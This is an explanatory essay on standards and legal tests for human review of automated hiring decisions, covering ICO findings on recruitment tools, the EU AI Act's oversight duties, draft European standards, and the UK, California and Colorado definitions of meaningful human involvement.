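# Standards for Human-AI Decision Routines in Hiring and Other Sectors

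## What a human-AI decision routine is

A human-AI decision routine is a short, fixed sequence of steps for making one kind of decision about people. It specifies what an AI system does, what a person does, and in what order. Employers, hospitals, courts, child-protection agencies and health insurers all use software that scores or ranks people or their cases. Many laws require a person to take part in the resulting decisions, but few specify what that person must do. A standards body or regulator can write the missing steps for its own sector. Most of the difficulties occur together in hiring, because software often sorts applications before anyone reads them.

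### One application, step by step

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spent most of 2025 asking employers how they use automated recruitment tools. Its *Key findings*, published in March 2026, describes one company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Suppose a graduate applies to this company, and its tool works like those in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*.

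The applicant first answers a few yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether she has the right to work in the UK or holds the required qualification. A "no" ends the application. A person's only role at this stage is to choose the questions and the accepted answers in advance.

The tool then turns her CV and typed answers into data and looks for particular words, skills or qualifications. She may also have to take a personality test or play a game that measures behaviour. A recruiter could compare the extracted data with the CV at this point, and might find a qualification that the software missed.

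The tool calculates a "fit" score from all this, using weights that the hiring manager set for traits such as adaptability. A human chose the weights, but did so before the candidate applied and without knowing anything about her.

Next the tool compares her score with a pass mark. If she falls below it, a scripted rejection email may go out at once. The employer could hold that email until somebody has read her application. If she passes, the tool ranks her against the other applicants or rates her red, amber or green.

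The hiring manager sees the scores and colours on a dashboard and can open each candidate's answers. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even though a manager clicked the button.

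A human manager makes the decision after a face-to-face interview. If software rejects an applicant before that stage without real human involvement, she may contest the decision, give her side and ask for a person to look again, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains.

### How many employers screen this way

Estimates of how many organisations use AI in hiring vary widely. SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting and 39% use it somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. The report gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. Figures from companies that serve jobseekers are much higher. Resume Genius (2026)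 surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and team members and found that 87% used AI in some part of recruitment and 58% used it to screen resumes. The headline figure in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* is 73% of employers.

The SHRM figure is the safer one to use for the United States, though it probably still overstates the use of AI in screening, since "recruiting" also includes job advertisements and interview scheduling. The trend is less clear. SHRM's *AI in HR* (2025) reported that 43% of organisations used AI for HR tasks, up from 26% a year earlier. The later figure of 39% is more likely to come from a different question or sample than from a fall in use.

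In Europe the numbers are lower. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, so the share using it to hire must be smaller. The *Student Recruitment Survey 2025*, from Britain's Institute of Student Employers (ISE), found that employers use plenty of technology in the early stages of student recruitment but that AI "isn't yet widely adopted". Even so, in an ISE survey that the ICO cites, 70% of employers expect to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. All these figures are for employers. The share of applicants who encounter an AI hiring tool is probably higher, because the largest employers are the most likely to have one and also attract the most applications.

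There are fewer figures on whether people or software reject candidates. The ICO cites a poll of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported a survey in which only 26% required human oversight of every rejection.

### A duty of oversight and a routine

"Keep a human in the loop" is the usual shorthand for a minimal duty of oversight, which requires only that a human be present somewhere between the software's output and its effect on a person. The employer with the red, amber and green candidates could claim in good faith to have met this duty, because a manager had access to every answer, had the training, and made the final click.

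Some employers do misjudge their own processes in this way. According to the *Introduction* to the ICO's findings, the regulator contacted 37 employers. Most of those it spoke to thought they were unlikely to be making automated decisions, but it concluded that 16 probably were. This proportion should not be treated as a national rate, because the ICO chose employers that appeared to use these tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* also says the findings come from "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation".

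In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, argues that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes. It also warns that rules based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear obligations.

A routine for the same stage of hiring might run to five lines:

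1. The system scores every eligible application and marks it above or below the pass mark. It sends nothing to the applicant.
2. A trained reviewer reads the CV and answers of each applicant below the mark, with the score hidden.
3. The reviewer records "interview" or "reject" and gives a reason that relates to the job.
4. The system shows its score. The reviewer may change the decision, and in that case writes down why.
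5. The employer sends the result, tells the applicant that software scored the application, and explains how to have a different person look again.

These five lines are an illustration, and nobody has shown that they improve hiring. An employer could choose differently on each one. For instance, reading every low-scoring application is expensive, so an employer might prefer to read a random sample. In the UK, the rejections that nobody reviewed would then count as automated decisions, which require legal safeguards. The lines also don't specify how long a reviewer must spend on each case.

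The routine adds records that can be checked. The ICO already lists what a reviewer needs: influence over the decision, authority to change it, the training to disagree with the tool, and the freedom not to give its output too much weight. But an employer can sincerely and mistakenly believe that it meets all these conditions. With the routine in place, an inspector can pick one rejected applicant and ask who read the application, when, and why they rejected it. A bored reviewer can still go through all five steps without thinking, but the records give the employer a chance of noticing.

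### Errors and the terms for them

A *recommendation* is any system output that bears on the decision, such as a score, rank, colour or written advice. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the recommendation and accepts or changes it. A *threshold* is a score at which the treatment of a case changes, such as the pass mark. Any threshold leads to two kinds of mistake. A *false rejection* is turning away someone who would have done the job well, and a *false acceptance* is letting through someone who would have done it badly. Raising the threshold produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

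Neither kind is rare. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews the published research on these tools and supports their use. Their scores predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a correlation of roughly 0.20 in the raw data and 0.40 after statistical correction, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Such corrections usually allow for unreliable performance ratings and for employers being able to rate only the people they hired.

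Suppose that applicants' scores and later performance together follow a bell curve, and that the tool passes the top-scoring half. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.40, the tool would turn away about 37 of every 100 people who belong in the better half of performers. At 0.20 it would turn away about 44, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

Human screeners are not an obvious remedy. Campion found that the tools' scores correlate with those of trained human raters at around 0.60, about as closely as the raters' scores correlate with one another, so a reviewer who disagrees with a tool's score is not necessarily right. A model that learns from human ratings can also learn the raters' biases, so Campion goes too far when he writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias".

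*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a recommendation without considering whether it is right, as the manager did with the red candidates. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. This rate is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, since a rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking. The *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, is far more informative, but calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One way to know this is to use *seeded errors*, which are known wrong recommendations that a tester places among the others to see whether reviewers notice.

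Other measures can be calculated without knowing who would have done the job well. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who pass a stage. If 3,000 of 6,000 men and 1,600 of 4,000 women pass, the rates are 50% and 40%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is 0.8 for the women. An employer can calculate this ratio on the day of the decision, but it doesn't measure whether the right men and women passed.

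Two organisations usually share responsibility for the tool. The *provider* develops it and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, here the employer, uses it. The provider knows how the tool produces the score, while the deployer controls whether anyone reads the applications at the bottom of the list. The ICO noted that many providers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but employers now use fit scores to make them.

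### Why routines differ by sector

Employers receive an average of 140 applications for each graduate vacancy, according to *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026). *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that 155 large companies hired about 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, or about 58 applications per hire.

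The number of cases limits the time available for each one. At five minutes each, 10,000 applications would take one reviewer 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. At thirty seconds each, they would take two weeks, but that is little more than the glance the red candidates received. Employers buy these tools to avoid the labour of reviewing every application, so any hiring routine has to ration reviewers' time. A judge setting bail has to consider each defendant's case anyway, so a bail routine can reasonably require a written reason for every decision.

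Sectors also differ in whether anyone later learns if a decision was right. A cancer that a screening programme misses will often show up later, and the programme can then check how the reader and the software each judged the scan. A court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but never whether a detained one would have. Employers similarly see how the people they hire perform but rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so their records contain almost no evidence of false rejections. A hiring routine therefore has to produce its own evidence, for example by inserting deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them, having a second person read a sample of rejections, or interviewing a few applicants who scored below the pass mark.

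Who is harmed by a mistake depends on the sector and the kind of error. In hiring, the employer pays for a false acceptance in wages, training and perhaps a dismissal. A false rejection mainly harms the applicant, who may not know that it happened. Unless someone else requires it, an employer therefore has little reason to look for false rejections, but good reason to guard against false acceptances. In cancer screening, both errors harm the patient, through a missed tumour or a needless biopsy. In child protection, wrongly closing a case can leave a child in danger, while wrongly opening one puts a family through an investigation. If a routine sends only one kind of recommendation to a reviewer, the review protects only the people whom errors of that kind would harm.

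### Two hopes for human review

People who call for human review usually want the reviewer to catch errors and someone to tell the person affected what happened, hear her side, and take responsibility for the result.

An employer could make better decisions without making the process any clearer to applicants. A careful reviewer might re-read every low-scoring application, advance several hundred good candidates and send everyone else a form letter. The graduate would still not know that software had scored her or whom to ask about it.

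The reverse is just as possible. An employer might give every applicant who complains a courteous conversation with a person who listens, explains the score and confirms it. Even if that person corrects every mistake they find, they review only the cases of applicants who complain, and applicants who do not know that software rejected them have little reason to do so. The ICO found that many employers had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision but did not properly tell candidates, in their privacy information, that automated decisions were being made.

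Human review that fails on both counts can still be useful to the organisation. The European Union document borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. A hiring manager who has thirty seconds per application and signs every rejection is at risk of taking the blame in this way.

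## Choosing between a technical standard, a binding rule and guidance

A hiring manager with thirty seconds per application depends on her employer for more time. Lawmakers, regulators, standards bodies and professional societies have different ways to require or recommend that employers provide it.

### Five instruments

A *binding regulation* creates duties that an authority can enforce with fines or orders. The EU's AI Act is the main example here. Lawmakers tend to write such duties broadly, because the same article has to cover CV scoring, exam marking and border control.

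A *harmonised standard* supplies technical detail. The European Commission requests it from European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, reviews the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that it complies.

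An *international standard*, usually from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, has no legal force of its own, though a law or a contract can require it. *Regulator's guidance*, such as the ICO's pages on recruitment, explains how the regulator interprets the law. A *professional guideline* relies on the profession's standing. For instance, the US Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes principles for validating selection tests. Employers don't have to follow them, but an expert witness in a discrimination case may well refer to them.

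| Instrument | Legal force | Time to produce | Cost to read | Who drafts it | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation | Binding | Usually years | Free | Governments and legislatures | New legislation |
| Harmonised standard | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | Years | Often a fee | Experts from national standards bodies | New draft, public comment and citation |
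| International standard | None by itself | Years | Often a fee | Experts from national standards bodies | New draft and ballot |
| Regulator's guidance | Not binding, but indicates how the regulator will apply the law | Often months | Free | Regulator's staff | New version at any time |
| Professional guideline | None by itself | Months or years | Often free | Members of the profession | New edition |

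A technical standard can take longer to write than a law takes to pass. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards appeared in the Official Journal only in October 2026. The delay was one reason for an amendment to the Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the Parliament and the Council adopted on 29 May 2026. That took about six months, which is exceptionally fast for EU legislation.

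Guidance can come much sooner. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, had a non-binding guide to human oversight ready by December 2025. The guide is already slightly out of date because it refers readers to a draft standard that the drafting committee has since split up, but the agency can correct that by issuing a new version.

What it costs to read a standard depends partly on the law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it accepted this for standards cited in the Official Journal but not for drafts.

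### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and splits responsibility for overseeing them between the provider and the employer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

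Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, lists further duties under the same article: following the provider's instructions for use, making sure input data are relevant and representative, and suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise.

For the manager who sees candidates rated red, amber or green, the provider must supply a way to overrule a red rating and enough information to understand it. The employer must train her and give her the authority to disagree with the rating. Neither article specifies whether she reads the CV before she sees the colour, how many red-rated applications she opens, or how long she spends on each.

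Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division poorly matches the psychology of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but research also links automation bias to workload, tiredness, training and accountability, most of which the employer controls. Yet the Act names automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as merely a duty to notify. A provider could easily add and document a dashboard warning telling the manager not to rely too heavily on the score, but she would still have thirty seconds to review each application.

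They would instead interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that work, and would use Article 26's words on competence and training to extend the duty to employers. This interpretation is plausible, but no court has tested it because the duties don't apply yet. Enforcement would still be hard, since it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision that a reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. An employer that records when each reviewer opened and closed an application would therefore have useful evidence, whether for or against itself.

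The EU AI Act's duties for hiring systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

### The draft standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In December 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reported that the committee's text on "logging, transparency and human oversight" was expected to go out for comment in January. By March 2026, Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2026) was listing a separate part on transparency and human oversight. By the summer, human oversight had its own part, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

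DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The text costs €105.20 or more, but the table of contents is available free in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). As of October 2026 the standard was still in development, so following it did not yet create a presumption of compliance.

The contents begin with risk management. There are headings on identifying risk scenarios, on how quickly a person would have to react, on choosing and documenting measures, and on "overload and conflict". The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories, to which hiring examples are added here:

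- *Retrospective review* looks back at what the system has done. A recruiter might read a sample of last week's rejections.
- *Alert-triggered intervention* brings in a person when a warning appears, for example after a sudden drop in the share of women who pass.
- *Continuous monitoring* has a person follow the system while it runs.

Later headings cover measures the deployer carries out, awareness of automation bias and testing for it, help with interpreting outputs, and training material. Four more cover the overseer's ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to bring the system to a safe state. The draft ends with the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

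The draft has no separate heading for the ordinary hiring case, in which a person approves each recommendation before it takes effect. The closest equivalent is a clause on technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". It applies to remote biometric identification, where Article 14 itself requires two people to confirm a match. For those systems, the draft also covers the review process and the reviewers' independence and competence. That is close to a full decision routine, so the drafting committee can evidently write one when the law specifies the human step.

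The timetable is tight. EN 18286 on quality management, the first AI Act standard to be cited, closed for comments on 22 January 2026, according to ETUC. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October, almost nine months later. If prEN 18229-3 moves at the same speed from the German comment deadline, it would be cited in the Official Journal in early July 2027, five months before the hiring duties begin. Citation could come later if comment periods in other countries end later or the Commission asks for changes.

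### What the standard leaves to the employer

DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is "not specific to any particular sector". An employer that buys a screening tool could find the draft useful, but it is not mainly about the employer's own routine.

More drafting time would not close the gap, because it follows from what the European Commission ordered. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but not Article 26, which contains the employer's duties. The Commission also reviews each standard against a checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. A rule that recruiters must spend five minutes on every rejected application would probably fail that review.

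The employer's routine therefore depends on the provider's instructions, the employer's own judgement and whatever national authorities publish. Article 26 obliges employers to follow the provider's instructions. A provider could include a complete review routine in them, but it has a commercial reason not to, because requiring employers to read every low-scoring application would remove much of the labour saving that it sells. An employer that uses tools from two providers might also receive two incompatible routines.

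National guidance could fill more of the gap. Spain's AESIA recommends that systems include a "forced error mode", which deliberately produces errors, and that employers assess staff after training. But its worked examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid, so Spanish recruiters have to work out for themselves how to apply the guidance to hiring.

A standard can be specific to one sector. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research centre, expects requirements that apply across sectors, with additional ones for particular sectors where necessary. A standard for hiring tools would still apply to the tool rather than the employer. To reach the employer, a labour or data protection authority would have to issue guidance, or a legislature would have to write the main steps into law.

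### International and personnel-assessment standards

ISO and IEC are preparing a document on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. Its ballot as a draft international standard ran from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026. A draft that passes this stage goes either to a final vote or straight to publication. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the draft at prices from €74.40. JRC notes that only standards with actual requirements can support a presumption of compliance in the EU, so this document, which offers guidance, could not. A regulator could still borrow from it when writing its own guidance.

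A better-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. JRC explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. This difference matters for false rejections in hiring, which mainly harm the applicant.

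ISO 10667, which covers the assessment of people at work, including selection, may be the most useful model. ISO published it in 2011 and revised it in 2020. One part sets requirements for the client, usually the employer that commissions the assessment, and another sets them for the service provider. The European work on AI oversight has no equivalent of the client part. However, ISO wrote the standard for assessment services in general, so a regulator would have to specify the steps that matter for AI, such as whether a reviewer sees the CV or the score first.

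### Prescribing steps or prescribing results

Engineers call a rule that prescribes steps a *design standard*. It might require a reviewer to read the CV before seeing the score. A *performance standard* prescribes a result and lets the employer choose the method. It might require reviewers to correct at least 80% of the system's wrong rejections.

Prescribed steps are easier to check than outcomes. An inspector can look up when a reviewer opened an application and when the score appeared without knowing whether the applicant deserved an interview, which hardly anyone in hiring finds out. A small company can also follow a list of steps without employing a statistician.

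A standard could lead everyone to follow a routine that doesn't work, and its steps may take years to remove. Laux and Ruschemeier make the related point that anyone who fixes the countermeasures to automation bias in advance for all uses is likely to miss what matters in a particular workplace.

When a requirement specifies a result rather than a method, employers can look for the cheapest method that works and change it when their software changes. JRC leans toward this approach for oversight. It doubts that a standard can list the right measures for every system, and asks for requirements on how providers select, implement and test those measures, leading to "verifiable outcomes".

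But someone has to measure the result, which is hard in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the employer invites four men and three women. The impact ratio is 75%, which misses the target, but inviting one more woman would make the two rates equal. Large employers' selection rates are steadier, but even for them a selection rate can't replace a catch rate, which has to be measured with seeded errors or something similar.

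A target can also distort behaviour. Reviewers who must catch 80% of wrong rejections could do so by overriding nearly every rejection, so the target would also need a limit on how many correct decisions they change for the worse. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias could similarly push providers towards systems that encourage people to correct too much.

They propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement changes as the evidence does. They call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system, and offer an expert-approved checklist as a cheaper alternative. A standard that refers to research would also leave small employers to work out what the research requires, and the findings don't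 always agree.

For hiring, a default routine that some employers may replace seems the most practical design. The regulator would publish a sequence of steps that any employer may adopt. An employer with enough applications to run a proper test could use a different routine if the test showed that its reviewers caught at least as many errors and made no more mistaken overrides. Harmonised standards already give providers a similar choice. Guidance is the better place for the steps because nobody yet knows which default is best, and a regulator can revise guidance within months. A duty to keep records of each review is a stronger candidate for binding law, since inspectors need the records whichever routine turns out to work.

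### Who should settle questions of rights

Some choices in a routine are not technical, such as how many good applicants an employer may wrongly reject to save reviewers' time, and whether a person reads every rejected application or only a sample. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that product safety law, on which the AI Act builds, compares measurable harm with an acceptable level of risk, while fundamental rights law tests whether a particular interference with a person's rights is proportionate. Standards committees have more practice comparing harm with acceptable risk than judging proportionality.

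Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 makes its standards. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and that the public cannot see who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to get the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes published, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication, but that anyone could ask to take part through their national standards body.

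In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a survey of JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. It argued that the work needs technical expertise, and that industry is bound to be central because companies are the main users of the standards. As safeguards, it noted that Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and review the final text, that the public can comment on drafts, and that member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation. The EU also gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for standards work in every field.

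The survey is evidence against the claim that most members come from industry, but it doesn't show who has the most influence. Some participants are more active than others, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission holds no official figures on who the members represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

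Public comment is also a weaker safeguard than usual for these standards. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip its final vote after a positive public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that, in that case, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. An equality group could therefore identify a serious fault in the oversight standard, and the standard could still be published unchanged.

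The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparent procedures. The decision covers only the Commission's handling of the process, not whether such a committee should settle questions of rights at all.

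A regulator can avoid much of this dispute by separating policy questions from technical ones. Lawmakers or a public authority would decide which applicants are entitled to human review and how many wrongful rejections are tolerable. The standards committee would specify what the software must log, how the override function works, and how to run the tests.

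## Defining when a person has really decided

Lawmakers need a test for whether an applicant has already had a human review before they can say which applicants must get one. In the UK and California, this test also determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply, because enough human involvement exempts a decision from them. The exemption is partly reasonable, since an applicant has less need of a second reviewer if a manager has really weighed up the application. But if the test is loose, an employer can get the same exemption by paying somebody to click "reject".

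After Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026), a post on the employment law blog Law and the Workplace, advised employers to consider changing how they use their tools so that they would be exempt from the new law. An employer could follow that advice by having recruiters read every application, but it could also try describing its software differently.

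Many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what its new guidance would cost and achieve. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The assessment infers that true use is low because people stay involved in many of these systems. The ICO's study of recruiters, published the same month, gives good reason to doubt that. The assessment also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but a manager who glances at each red candidate before rejecting them could truthfully say that too.

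### Three legal tests

The table sets out the UK and California tests, and the two versions that Colorado's Department of Law proposed in August 2026.

| Test | A decision falls under the rules if | What takes it outside |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No person had meaningful involvement in taking it | Someone with the authority, discretion and competence to change the result considers whether it is right before it takes effect |
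| California | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement | A reviewer who understands the output analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |
| Colorado, Standard 1 | The output had more than a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | Evidence that the person's judgement was independent of the output |
| Colorado, Standard 2 | The output was a substantial factor | Evidence that a person with authority and expertise independently reviewed other substantial information |

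Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO does not count someone as meaningfully involved if they simply apply the software's result, nor does it count the managers and psychologists who configure a scoring model in advance. The rules apply only if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The article has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

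The UK guidance on this still appears to be a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and has promised to publish a revised impact assessment with the final text and, separately, guidance on recruitment. For now, employers have the statute, the draft and the ICO's report on recruitment. The ICO says it expects employers to follow its guidance.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises the three-part test for human involvement in California's regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the business has decided without human involvement.

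Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that this was too weak. An earlier draft covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the final version covers only those that replace or "substantially replace" them. Commenters feared that businesses could now avoid the rules with minimal human involvement, as they argued businesses had already done with New York City's law on hiring tools. Some asked the agency to explicitly require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

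In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency refused, arguing that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. It added that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules. This interpretation helps, but it would be more useful in the regulation itself, and it doesn't settle whether thirty seconds is enough. Businesses, by contrast, worried that no reviewer could read everything "relevant". The agency replied that reviewers need not read "all" of it. So a recruiter must analyse something besides the score, but how much remains unclear.

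### Colorado's two versions

Colorado's law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. Software that only condenses CVs therefore seems to fall outside the law, even if the recruiter never learns what the summary omitted.

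The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered the two standards for public comment. Both presumed that a score, rank or recommendation had materially influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it (or it filtered what they saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer could try to rebut this presumption.

Standard 1 made it difficult to show that a person had really decided. An employer had to show that the manager recorded a judgement before seeing the score, never saw the score, went against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average, or else offer other persuasive evidence of independent judgement. Under Standard 2, the manager could look at the score first if she also reviewed substantial information of another kind and her decision was consistent with that information. The score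 could have some influence, as long as the other information played a significantly larger part.

Fisher Phillips wrote in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that this choice would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. In the view of Byte Back (2026), another law firm's blog, employers would find it easier to stay outside the law under Standard 2.

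The interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The draft kept the presumption but also allowed employers to rebut it by pointing to consistently applied cut-offs, an option that only Standard 1 had offered in August.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, had wanted the opposite presumption, that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law wherever a human "retains full decision authority". That would be a mistake, because the manager who glanced at the red candidates had full authority over all of them and didn't use it. The privacy group EPIC thought even the October draft was too generous, and testified that many of its rules would let employers and other deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

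Colorado's Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November, but they are not yet final and a court order has paused enforcement. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes a presumption that seems broader than the October one. It applies if the employer reviewed the score "before or during the decision-making process". In rebuttal, the employer can now offer a decision that goes against the score, along with evidence that the reviewer had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review.

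In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it if there is evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list.

### What employers claimed and what the ICO found

The ICO gathered its evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers that saw their tools as decision support generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand which candidates would go forward. They argued that this meant a person was meaningfully involved.

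The ICO was not persuaded, because employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants ranked near the bottom, and in some cases nobody intervened at all.

The employers' argument was sound for the people the managers selected. A manager who picks 200 names from the top of a list of 10,000 may well have made 200 careful decisions. But she has also turned down 9,800 people, and choosing the 200 by hand doesn't show that she considered any of the rest.

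The findings are limited evidence about the legal test. The ICO describes what it "frequently saw" but doesn't say how many applications nobody read. It also finished collecting evidence just before Article 22A came into force, so the study can't show whether the new definition has changed how managers behave. The ICO maintains that its older guidance already ruled out token involvement. If so, many employers had misunderstood or ignored a similar test for years, and putting it in a statute may not change that.

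### One campaign, several answers

In the ICO's red, amber and green case, the same manager, with the same training and authority, carried out both meaningful and token reviews in one campaign. She rubber-stamped the red rejections, while a successful candidate in such a process has their score, profile and answers weighed up by a person. A test applied to the whole campaign, or to the manager's job description, would therefore give the wrong result for some candidates. The ICO says an employer relying on human involvement must provide it for every candidate at that stage, for example by having a recruiter go through all the scores, profiles and answers, with CVs to hand, before deciding on each person.

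To compare the tests, suppose the manager reads the answers and CVs of the green candidates and some amber ones, always after seeing the colour. "Inside" means that the rules on automated decisions apply. The UK entries for red and green candidates come from the ICO's report, and the other entries follow from the wording of each test.

| Candidate | UK | California | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 |
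|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, glanced at and rejected | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Amber, never opened and rejected | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Amber, read and rejected | Outside | Outside | Probably inside | Probably outside |
| Green, read and invited | Outside | Outside | Probably inside | Probably outside |

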